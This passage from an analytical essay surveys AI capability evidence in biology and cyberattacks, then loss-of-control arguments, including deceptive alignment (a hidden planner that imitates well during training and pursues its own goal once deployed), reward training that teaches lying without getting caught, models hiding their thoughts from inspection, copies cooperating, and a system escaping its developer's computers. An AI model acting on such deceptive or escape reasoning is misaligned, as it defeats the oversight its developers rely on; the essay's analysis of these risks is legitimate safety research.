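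OpenAI's cyber ratings rose quickly over the same period. OpenAI had rated earlier models High, but in August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI has since given the same rating to GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), and to GPT-6 Cyber, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

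The wording behind these ratings may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late October, Help Net Security still cited the April 2025 version.

### Virologists' questions

Whether a model can bring a novice closer to a specialist's ability depends partly on whether it has specialists' knowledge, including practical knowledge that isn't in textbooks. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test* to measure this. Dozens of virologists contributed to its 322 questions, which combine text with images and cover solving problems in laboratory work.

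Virologists who could use the internet correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 43.8% on the test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them.

The virologists could have judged most statements correctly and still averaged a low score, because a typical question lists several statements and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. With five statements, someone who judges each correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time, while 85% accuracy on each statement raises that to 44%. A moderate advantage on each statement can therefore double the score.

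This is stronger evidence than the results on GPQA, the science test discussed earlier, because it compares the model with individual specialists on their own subjects. o3's result still falls just short of superhuman depth, since about one virologist in 17 did at least as well. Later models would probably score higher. As with GPQA, even a perfect score would show only knowledge that some specialist already had. That would be enough for CB-1, because the threshold concerns known weapons.

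The test also shows that a model can learn some tacit knowledge by imitation. Specialists describe failed experiments in papers, manuals and online discussions, and a model trained on all of these can learn to recognize common problems. But a model that can answer questions about a procedure may not be able to help a novice carry it out.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that directly. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented a longer virology procedure. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a participant completed the core of the procedure.

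About four of the 77 people in the group with language models did so (5.2%), compared with about five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference. The groups also showed no statistically significant difference on any single task.

However, the trial had too few successes to rule out a fairly large effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six points in favour of the group with models. A six-point gain would nearly double the completion rate.

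There were also signs of a smaller benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

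A modest benefit on each task could matter in a long procedure. If a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three steps, the chance of completing all three is 6.4%. If a model raises the chance for each step by a factor of 1.4, to 56%, the chance of completing all three rises to 17.6%. The trial found no such rise in the completion rate, and the range for each task includes the possibility of no effect.

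This is probably partly because text leaves out much of what laboratory workers learn with their hands. A written protocol may not describe how a healthy sample looks or how firmly to handle it, because anyone who has worked beside an experienced colleague already knows. A novice may also fail to notice a mistake, and so never ask about it. A supervisor in the room could see the mistake, but a model that receives typed questions depends on what the novice reports. The *Virology Capabilities Test* avoids this difficulty because virologists have already identified the problem and put it into words.

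Imitation training can copy only what people have recorded. More video of laboratory work would add to that record, and a model watching through a camera could correct some mistakes as they happened. Models released since the trial also reason much better and are more useful with images. The trial therefore tells us little about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026, but it shows that a high score on written questions is not enough to establish CB-1. Developers who treat their models as having reached the threshold do so partly as a precaution.

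### A network attack in 32 steps

A model can run the software needed for a cyberattack itself, so this gap between knowing how to carry out an attack and being able to do it largely disappears. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far they get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

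In one AISI study, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of the attack with a budget of 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Developers have since released stronger models.

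These results are mainly evidence that models can combine many known skills in a long sequence. AISI's staff designed the network and knew that it could be taken over, so the simulation doesn't require a model to discover a method that experts lack. But the range of skills is wide, and a specialist in one part of the attack might need help with another. Persistence also matters. If every step had to succeed on the first try, a model with a 90% success rate per step would finish 3.4% of its attempts, while one with a 96.3% rate would finish 30%. The better model might know no new techniques but make fewer mistakes or recover from more of them.

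AISI also cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that the test didn't penalize the models for setting off alarms. The results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-protected company. The test is closer to OpenAI's High level, which requires success only against reasonably well-protected targets, than to its Critical level.

### Flaws that nobody had found

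To give Astra the Critical rating, OpenAI needed evidence that the model could discover unknown flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training. So the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

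*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Somebody had already found every one of those flaws, so this result can't establish superhuman depth. Finding new flaws is better evidence. According to NDTV, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity. They also used it to develop attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

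Specialists have examined both programs for many years. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results. It therefore found flaws that people and earlier models had missed. Of all these evaluations, this result comes closest to superhuman depth.

Finding a flaw that people missed doesn't prove depth, for much the same reason that some Erdős problems were poor evidence of it. A flaw may survive because it is hard to recognize or because nobody has looked carefully at that part of the code. Large programs contain millions of lines, and models can read far more of them than a team of people can. To separate skill from the amount of searching, researchers would have to give the best human specialists and the model the same code and similar resources, then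 compare what each missed. OpenAI's Critical rating doesn't require this comparison, because its definition doesn't mention the best human.

Cyberattacks are easier to check than biological designs, which may explain why models reached OpenAI's Critical level in cyber while Anthropic kept its models below CB-2. An attack on a copy of a program either works or fails, often within seconds, so developers can reward success directly, as they can with a proof in Lean. A new biological design may take months of laboratory work to check. Neither company has published enough to show how much of its models' cyber ability comes from such rewards. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that the model's cyber skill probably came from its general capabilities and not from targeted training. But general capabilities come from both imitation and reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show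 how much each contributed.

### More attackers or worse attacks

In 2024 Anthropic justified its weapons threshold mainly by the number of people who could do harm, according to the policy listed in AGORA, a database of AI rules, as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Very few people now have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. Acquiring the skill takes years of training, usually among colleagues who might notice a dangerous interest. If a model can replace that training, people who want to use such a weapon but would never have become specialists could do so.

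The argument about depth concerns the worst possible outcome. OpenAI associates its Critical level in biology with millions of deaths, compared with the thousands in its definition of severe harm. It also warns that society would have few safeguards. Doctors have tests, treatments or vaccines for many known diseases, but they can't prepare them in advance for a disease that nobody has seen.

The comparison depends on the expected number of deaths per year, which is the number of people or teams able to attack, multiplied by the chance that each one tries in a given year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the deaths from a successful attack. The numbers below are invented, except the 5% success rate, which is close to the completion rate in the laboratory trial.

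| | Known weapon, many new attackers | Novel weapon, few new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| People or teams newly able to try | 10 million | 100 |
| Chance that each tries in a year | One in 1 million | One in 100,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 50% |
| Deaths from a successful attack | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 500 | 500 |

The totals are equal, but small changes to the assumptions would make them differ. If each team had a one in 1,000 chance of trying, perhaps because a government had ordered it to, the novel weapon would account for 50,000 expected deaths a year. If the known weapon could also kill a million people, spreading access to it would account for 500,000 such deaths. That possibility weakens any claim that breadth threatens only smaller disasters. Anthropic's CB-1 covers only weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

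Nobody has good estimates of how many people would try, but the misuse that companies detect offers a little evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The company's report, quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), describes about 35 research efforts at institutions linked to hostile states over 30 days. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had possible military uses.

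These cases suggest that a threshold for novices would miss an important group of users. They don't show that novices are the smaller danger, because trained scientists at known institutions may be easier to identify, and novices may give up when safeguards turn them away. Anthropic's safeguards have shifted toward more capable users. The company said its 2025 models were too weak to help sophisticated users with dangerous biology, so it had mainly tried to keep novices from recreating known weapons. It said it could no longer give assurance that its current models were too weak to help sophisticated users.

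The two dangers need different protection. Automatic filters that stop most harmful requests can protect well against a large number of unskilled users, but a well-funded team can keep looking for a way around the filters, or steal the model. Anthropic therefore recommends CB-2 safeguards that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past reliably. It suggests security of roughly the fourth of five levels in a scheme by RAND, an American research organization. For CB-1 it asks only for protection against individuals and relatively small teams.

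In cybersecurity, depth can also reduce the danger. When a model finds an unknown flaw and the software's developers fix it, attackers can no longer use that flaw against anyone who installs the fix. OpenAI sent Linux's developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, according to NDTV. This works only if defenders get the findings first and act on them, which is one reason OpenAI restricts access. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports on the limits for Astra. Biology has no equally quick fix, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

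Depth may soon spread beyond a few users. GPT-6.1 Terra reached the Critical level less than two months after Astra, and its price per token is a tenth of Astra's. OpenAI offers Terra to ordinary subscribers and suggests using it to read invoices. Help Net Security reports that Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. If those protections failed, any subscriber could use an ability that had recently required OpenAI's most advanced model.

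## Loss of control: whether broad, human-level systems would be enough

The weapons thresholds are mostly about people misusing a model. Loss of control is a different danger, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop or correct them. In the worst case, humanity permanently loses power or dies out. Some researchers think this would take systems far deeper than any human expert. Others think that broad systems of roughly human ability could cause it if there were enough of them, or could build the deeper systems that would. Training also matters, because a model that copies people may behave very differently from an equally capable one that pursues rewards.

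### Why an imitator should be safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept everyone's death. A system that did both would be such a bad imitation of a human that anyone could tell the difference, so this behaviour should become less likely as imitators improve.

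This argument doesn't depend on the earlier claim that progress from imitation slows near human ability, because an imitator could predict text far better than any person and still write only what a person would write. Cohen and Hutter don't extend the argument to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. They think these agents could well be dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

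One weakness is that the argument compares one imitator with one human. Nobody has ever run ten thousand copies of themselves at a hundred times normal speed, so there is no record of what a person would do in that position. Each copy would presumably still object to human extinction. But no individual has ever controlled humanity, and this is weaker evidence that ten thousand fast copies of one person couldn't than that a single imitator couldn't.

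### A planner hidden inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. Most of them suppose that training for accurate imitation could produce a part of the network that pursues a goal of its own. The most serious adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others on what they called deceptive alignment:

1. Training on human behaviour produces a network that contains a planner with its own goal.
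2. The planner works out that it is part of a program on a computer, and that training will change it if the network imitates badly.
3. It makes the network imitate well for as long as training lasts.
4. Once people put the network to use, the planner pursues its own goal, which taking control would help it achieve.

Nobody could distinguish this network from an honest imitator by its behaviour in training.

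Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner would have no reason to form the beliefs in step 2. In imitation training, the network makes a prediction, the software adjusts the network's parameters, and nothing the network does visibly affects the outside world. A planner needs to know a lot about the world to predict people, but it doesn't need to believe that it can act there, so training would not favour that belief.

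Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the planner would survive training. The network must contain some other part that works out what a human would do, and the planner's only useful function during training is to approve that part's output. They argue that this requires no intelligence, so training would tend to replace the planner with a fixed "yes" or put its parameters to better use. They don't consider the argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and is harder to make if the planner shares parameters with the part that imitates.

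Both answers are much weaker once developers add reinforcement learning. An agent that spends hours on a programming task sees the results of its own actions, so it needs to represent a lasting world that it can change. A planner is also useful in such an agent, because better plans earn more reward, so training doesn't favor replacing it with a fixed "yes". Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper was about agents trained on rewards, and that its argument had to change before it could apply to imitators. Their reasons for ruling out a hidden planner in an imitator don't rule one out in most current models, though this doesn't show that reward training produces one.

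Four of the other objections come from Yudkowsky, Branwen and David Krueger, an AI researcher. Reinforcement learning weakens the answers to these as well.

| Objection | Cohen and Hutter's answer for imitators | After training on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a task in the best possible way is a simpler idea than doing it as a human would, so an imitator may learn the simpler one (Krueger) | Nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so this idea fits the data badly | The answer fails, because a reward favours whatever works best |
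| A network that can imitate human planning contains a planner, which will plan to take control (Yudkowsky) | The planner only works out what a person would do, and nothing carries out any other plan | Weaker, because training favours plans that succeed and software carries them out |
| Good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and the part that chooses may seek control to improve its predictions (Yudkowsky) | Its choices have never affected anything outside the computation, so it has no reason to think they could | Weaker, because an agent sees its actions change files and websites |
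| An imitator may continue a story about an AI that takes over the world (Branwen) | The human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story contains no plan that works | Depends on whether the model now knows more about gaining power than any author does |

Of the answers in the table, only the one to Branwen depends on models lacking superhuman depth. A model with that depth could write a story in which the plan works.

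The sixth objection, from the researcher Paul Christiano, is that an imitator might explain its data as a broadcast from intelligent beings outside our world, who could then insert harmful mistakes. Cohen and Hutter answer that the same data has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve such beings. Reward training makes little difference to that answer.

### Byrnes on reward and ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes credits imitation with most of what language models can do and thinks it keeps them fairly safe, but he expects developers to move beyond it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) first asks how an AI could achieve something very difficult, such as running an innovative company for years. Almost any random series of actions would fail, so the AI needs some way to find the actions that succeed. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in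 practice. The AI can copy skilled people, or it can search for actions that lead to the outcomes it aims for. He calls this search consequentialism. It is the basis of reinforcement learning and of programs that plan ahead using a model of the world.

Byrnes uses "ruthless" to mean indifferent to people's welfare, and to rules, except where these affect the system's own goals. An imitator is not ruthless by default, because the people it copies mostly aren't. A system that learns from outcomes will adopt any behavior that earns reward. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a lie and loses 5 if someone catches the lie. Lying raises its expected score whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%, so the agent can increase its score by becoming more honest or by hiding its lies better. Byrnes says this kind of training turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

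In his account, superhuman depth alone doesn't make a system dangerous. He is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design computer chips. AlphaGo Zero learned only from whether it won and surpassed every human player, but it could only choose where to put a stone. The danger comes when a system that pursues outcomes in the same way can also act across the whole world, which requires breadth.

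Byrnes sees two ways this could happen. If language models continue to depend mainly on imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that does. If developers instead take language models far beyond human knowledge, they will have to rely on consequentialism, and the models will lose the good behaviour they copied from people. He expects a new kind of AI but thinks the danger is the same either way.

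Byrnes defends this with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented writing, science and industry without an outside teacher. To do something comparable, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would accumulate. He concludes that they would have to judge ideas by results and then train on the successful ones, which would gradually dilute the influence of human writing. If each simulated decade added as much training material as the models started with, human writing would make up about 1% of the total after a thousand years.

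### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters pointed out that people also learn from consequences, yet most are not ruthless, and they have built a civilization. Byrnes agrees, and credits the social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks a similar solution for AI probably exists and is trying to find one, but nobody yet knows how to write such a reward. His claim is about what developers will get with current methods, and he does not rule out a safer form of reinforcement learning.

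One commenter thought that ordinary selection might be enough to make an AI trustworthy. People evolved to be trustworthy partly because others are good at spotting fakes, and keeping up a pretence takes effort. Developers can check an AI much more thoroughly than people check each other, since they can watch everything it does, examine its network and have equally capable AI systems judge it. Byrnes answered that a ruthless system could copy any honest behaviour that benefits it and drop it when the benefit ends. He also expects that if developers train a model on what they find inside its network, it will learn to hide its thoughts. The commenter conceded that the checks would have to improve as fast as the systems do. Neither had evidence about whether detection would keep up with deception.

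Character training teaches a model to behave according to a description of good character. Another commenter proposed repeating it throughout a model's long learning process, so that its share of the training would never shrink to nothing. The commenter thought this would more likely than not produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes replied that character training works because people who write that they will be honest usually go on to write something honest. A model that had moved far enough from human writing might no longer connect saying it will be honest with being honest.

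A third objection was that a perfect imitator of humans would also invent new fields, because humans do. On this view, if language models in a sealed box failed to do so, it would be because they imitated humans poorly. Byrnes answered that models can't imitate the process of learning, but this applies more to present language models than to imitation in general, as the earlier discussion of frozen weights showed.

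The sealed box is also an extreme case. Developers now train models on tasks that last hours or days, starting from a base of human text, so we can't tell from Byrnes's argument how ruthless to expect these models to be. He named some results that would count against his argument. He would "definitely" feel confused if a company used rewards alone, with no imitation stage, and got a capable model that wasn't ruthless. He would probably feel confused if reinforcement learning made a model's written reasoning unrecognizable in any language and the model still behaved well.

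### Many copies without greater depth

Byrnes presents superintelligence as the danger, but in one of his examples no individual system is deeper than the best people. Anyone who could build an AI with all the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann could almost certainly run a million copies that think faster than he did and share what they learn. Byrnes considers the whole group a superintelligence. He also notes that Stalin gained control over 200 million people with only human intelligence.

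*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that human projects often wait for the one person with a particular skill, whereas a team of AIs could copy the member that has it. The copies would never get tired or ill. The essay estimates that such advantages might make AIs several times more productive than equally intelligent people. It also warns that a million Einsteins would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for results that can't be sped up, even an unlimited number of copies can make the project at most ten times faster.

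Another of Byrnes's examples suggests that no number of people can replace depth. He imagines a time before linear algebra existed, and a long line of capable adults who each have an hour to work on it before passing their notes to the next person. He thinks they would never invent it, because each would need much longer than an hour to absorb the concepts in the notes well enough to add to them.

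The two examples differ in how long each worker can learn. A million von Neumanns could each study a subject for years, while copies of a model with fixed weights may be more like the people in the line. If so, copies would be much more useful for work that applies existing concepts than for work that requires new ones.

Taking control may mostly require broad knowledge of existing methods rather than new discoveries. Stalin took power without new science, and a group of broad systems would already know a lot about law, finance, programming and persuasion. But governments and companies have had a long time to prepare defences against familiar methods, and they could use AI too. The less depth the systems have, the more they would depend on surprise, numbers or careless defenders.

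Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. A vote among them can't correct a false belief they all learned, and a trick that fools one copy may fool all of them.

It is also unclear whether the copies would cooperate. One commenter on Byrnes's essay thought ruthless AIs might do great damage but never take control, because people and other AIs would learn not to deal with them. Byrnes answered that copies could work together if they all wanted the same state of the world, rather than each seeking its own advantage.

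### AI systems that do AI research

Broad systems that couldn't take control themselves might still do the AI research needed to build deeper ones that could. If an AI system designs a better successor, that successor may also be better at designing the next one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that many forecasts of explosive progress rely on this idea, and cite a 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues as an example.

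The strength of this feedback depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes developing the next 20% faster. The following generations would take 10 months, 8.3 months and so on, and an unlimited number would fit into six years. If the work also became 20% harder each time, every generation would still take 12 months. Real progress would also run into limits on computing power long before the sixth year.

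Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI.

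Claude does best when someone else has set a measurable goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview's result superhuman, but the comparison doesn't show what the best specialist could do with more time.

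In a larger project, agents investigated whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't work as well on full-sized models. Both results come from tasks with a clear score, like Go, and optimization beyond demonstrations works best on such tasks.

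### Two rejected papers

Research without a clear score is harder to test. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that had been written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the answers couldn't be looked up online. They gave the main question of each paper to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

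The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. They criticized poorly justified experiments and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' records to find out what had gone wrong. The agents started with research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent and ignored the paper's length limits.

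The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats but did not redesign the experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw almost all the same failures, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result describes the models available in mid-2026 better than those available at the end of the year.

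### Whether the missing part is research judgment

Good researchers can judge which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. This judgment is a form of depth, because people acquire it by working in a field for years, and knowing many other fields is a poor substitute. But the agents failed at things that don't require superhuman depth. The authors were specialists in their questions, though not necessarily the best in the world, and even a competent student would have kept to the page limit that the agents exceeded.

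The scores also suggest that a lack of ideas wasn't the main problem. One of the papers got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark. The agents had more trouble later, when they needed to recognize that an experiment couldn't answer the question and start again.

Neither imitation nor reinforcement learning easily teaches a model when to give up on an approach. Published papers describe the approach that worked and usually leave out the months spent on others, so they contain few examples of giving up at the right time. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and it may not be clear until much later whether changing direction was right.

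Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had made a mistake, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This shows one generation of models improving on another at the same decisions, but not that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had erred.

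The company also argues that poor judgment might not prevent rapid progress. Major new ideas in AI come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions takes up 5% of researchers' time and machines do everything else instantly, each researcher could in principle direct 20 times as much work. But experiments would still need computing power and time, and badly chosen ones would waste both.

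*Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that the value of deeper researchers depends on how much people now overlook. If progress mostly requires a long series of routine experiments, even a superintelligent researcher might be only about three times as productive. If people often miss breakthroughs they could have made from existing data, it might be a thousand times as productive. The essay doesn't choose between these possibilities. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that specialists do miss solutions within reach of known techniques, but this may not carry over to AI research, because mathematicians can check a proof without training a new model.

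Automated AI research may therefore need much less than superhuman depth to get started. Thousands of copies of a system with the judgment of an ordinary good researcher might be able to build its successor. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents didn't yet have that judgment.

### Whether depth in AI research would spread to other fields

Even if AI systems took over AI research completely, their successors might not become superhuman at anything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that systems get good at what they can practise, and that they can practise very few things in a data centre. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects isolated AI researchers to produce systems that score better and better on the available tests without becoming much better at most real work.

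Human writing contains plenty of computer code but few complete records of how people carry out most other work. A president's biography, for example, doesn't include the thousands of decisions, and their results, that someone would need to practise on. Reed compares learning from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. Learning more from each example wouldn't solve the problem, because many tasks have no examples.

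He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. A system that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation of the task is accurate. Success in business depends partly on what customers would choose if offered a new product, which nobody knows until someone offers it. Even in programming, Reed reports, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one widely used test.

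If Reed is right, superhuman depth will arrive one field at a time as companies put AI to work and collect the results. This would be slower than a sudden improvement inside a laboratory, and people outside would see it happening. He doesn't think this makes superintelligence impossible, and he warns readers that he makes his claims boldly and often flippantly.

One reader replied that the ability to generalize can appear suddenly after enough training, so practice in a few fields might unexpectedly carry over to many. Companies could get that practice by starting with industries where AI is easy to use. Nobody knows how much training such a change would take, or whether it would happen.

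A more persuasive reply is that a system doesn't need practice in every field if it can learn new ones quickly. Reed anticipates this reply and answers that AI researchers couldn't develop a good general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Human history counts against that answer. As Byrnes points out, people built modern science and industry with the same kind of brain they had in prehistoric Africa. That brain didn't evolve by doing linear algebra or company accounts, but people learned to do both. But they still needed years of practice in each new field, so even a system that learned as well as people do would have to spend time in the world before it became an expert.

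The risk of losing control also depends on which fields systems become superhuman in first. Inside a data centre, models can get almost unlimited practice at programming and at attacking computer systems, and they have already found security flaws that specialists had missed. A system could become superhuman at both without any of the experience that Reed considers necessary for politics, business or war. It might then be able to escape from its developer's computers, but it would still have little skill in dealing with the people trying to shut it down.
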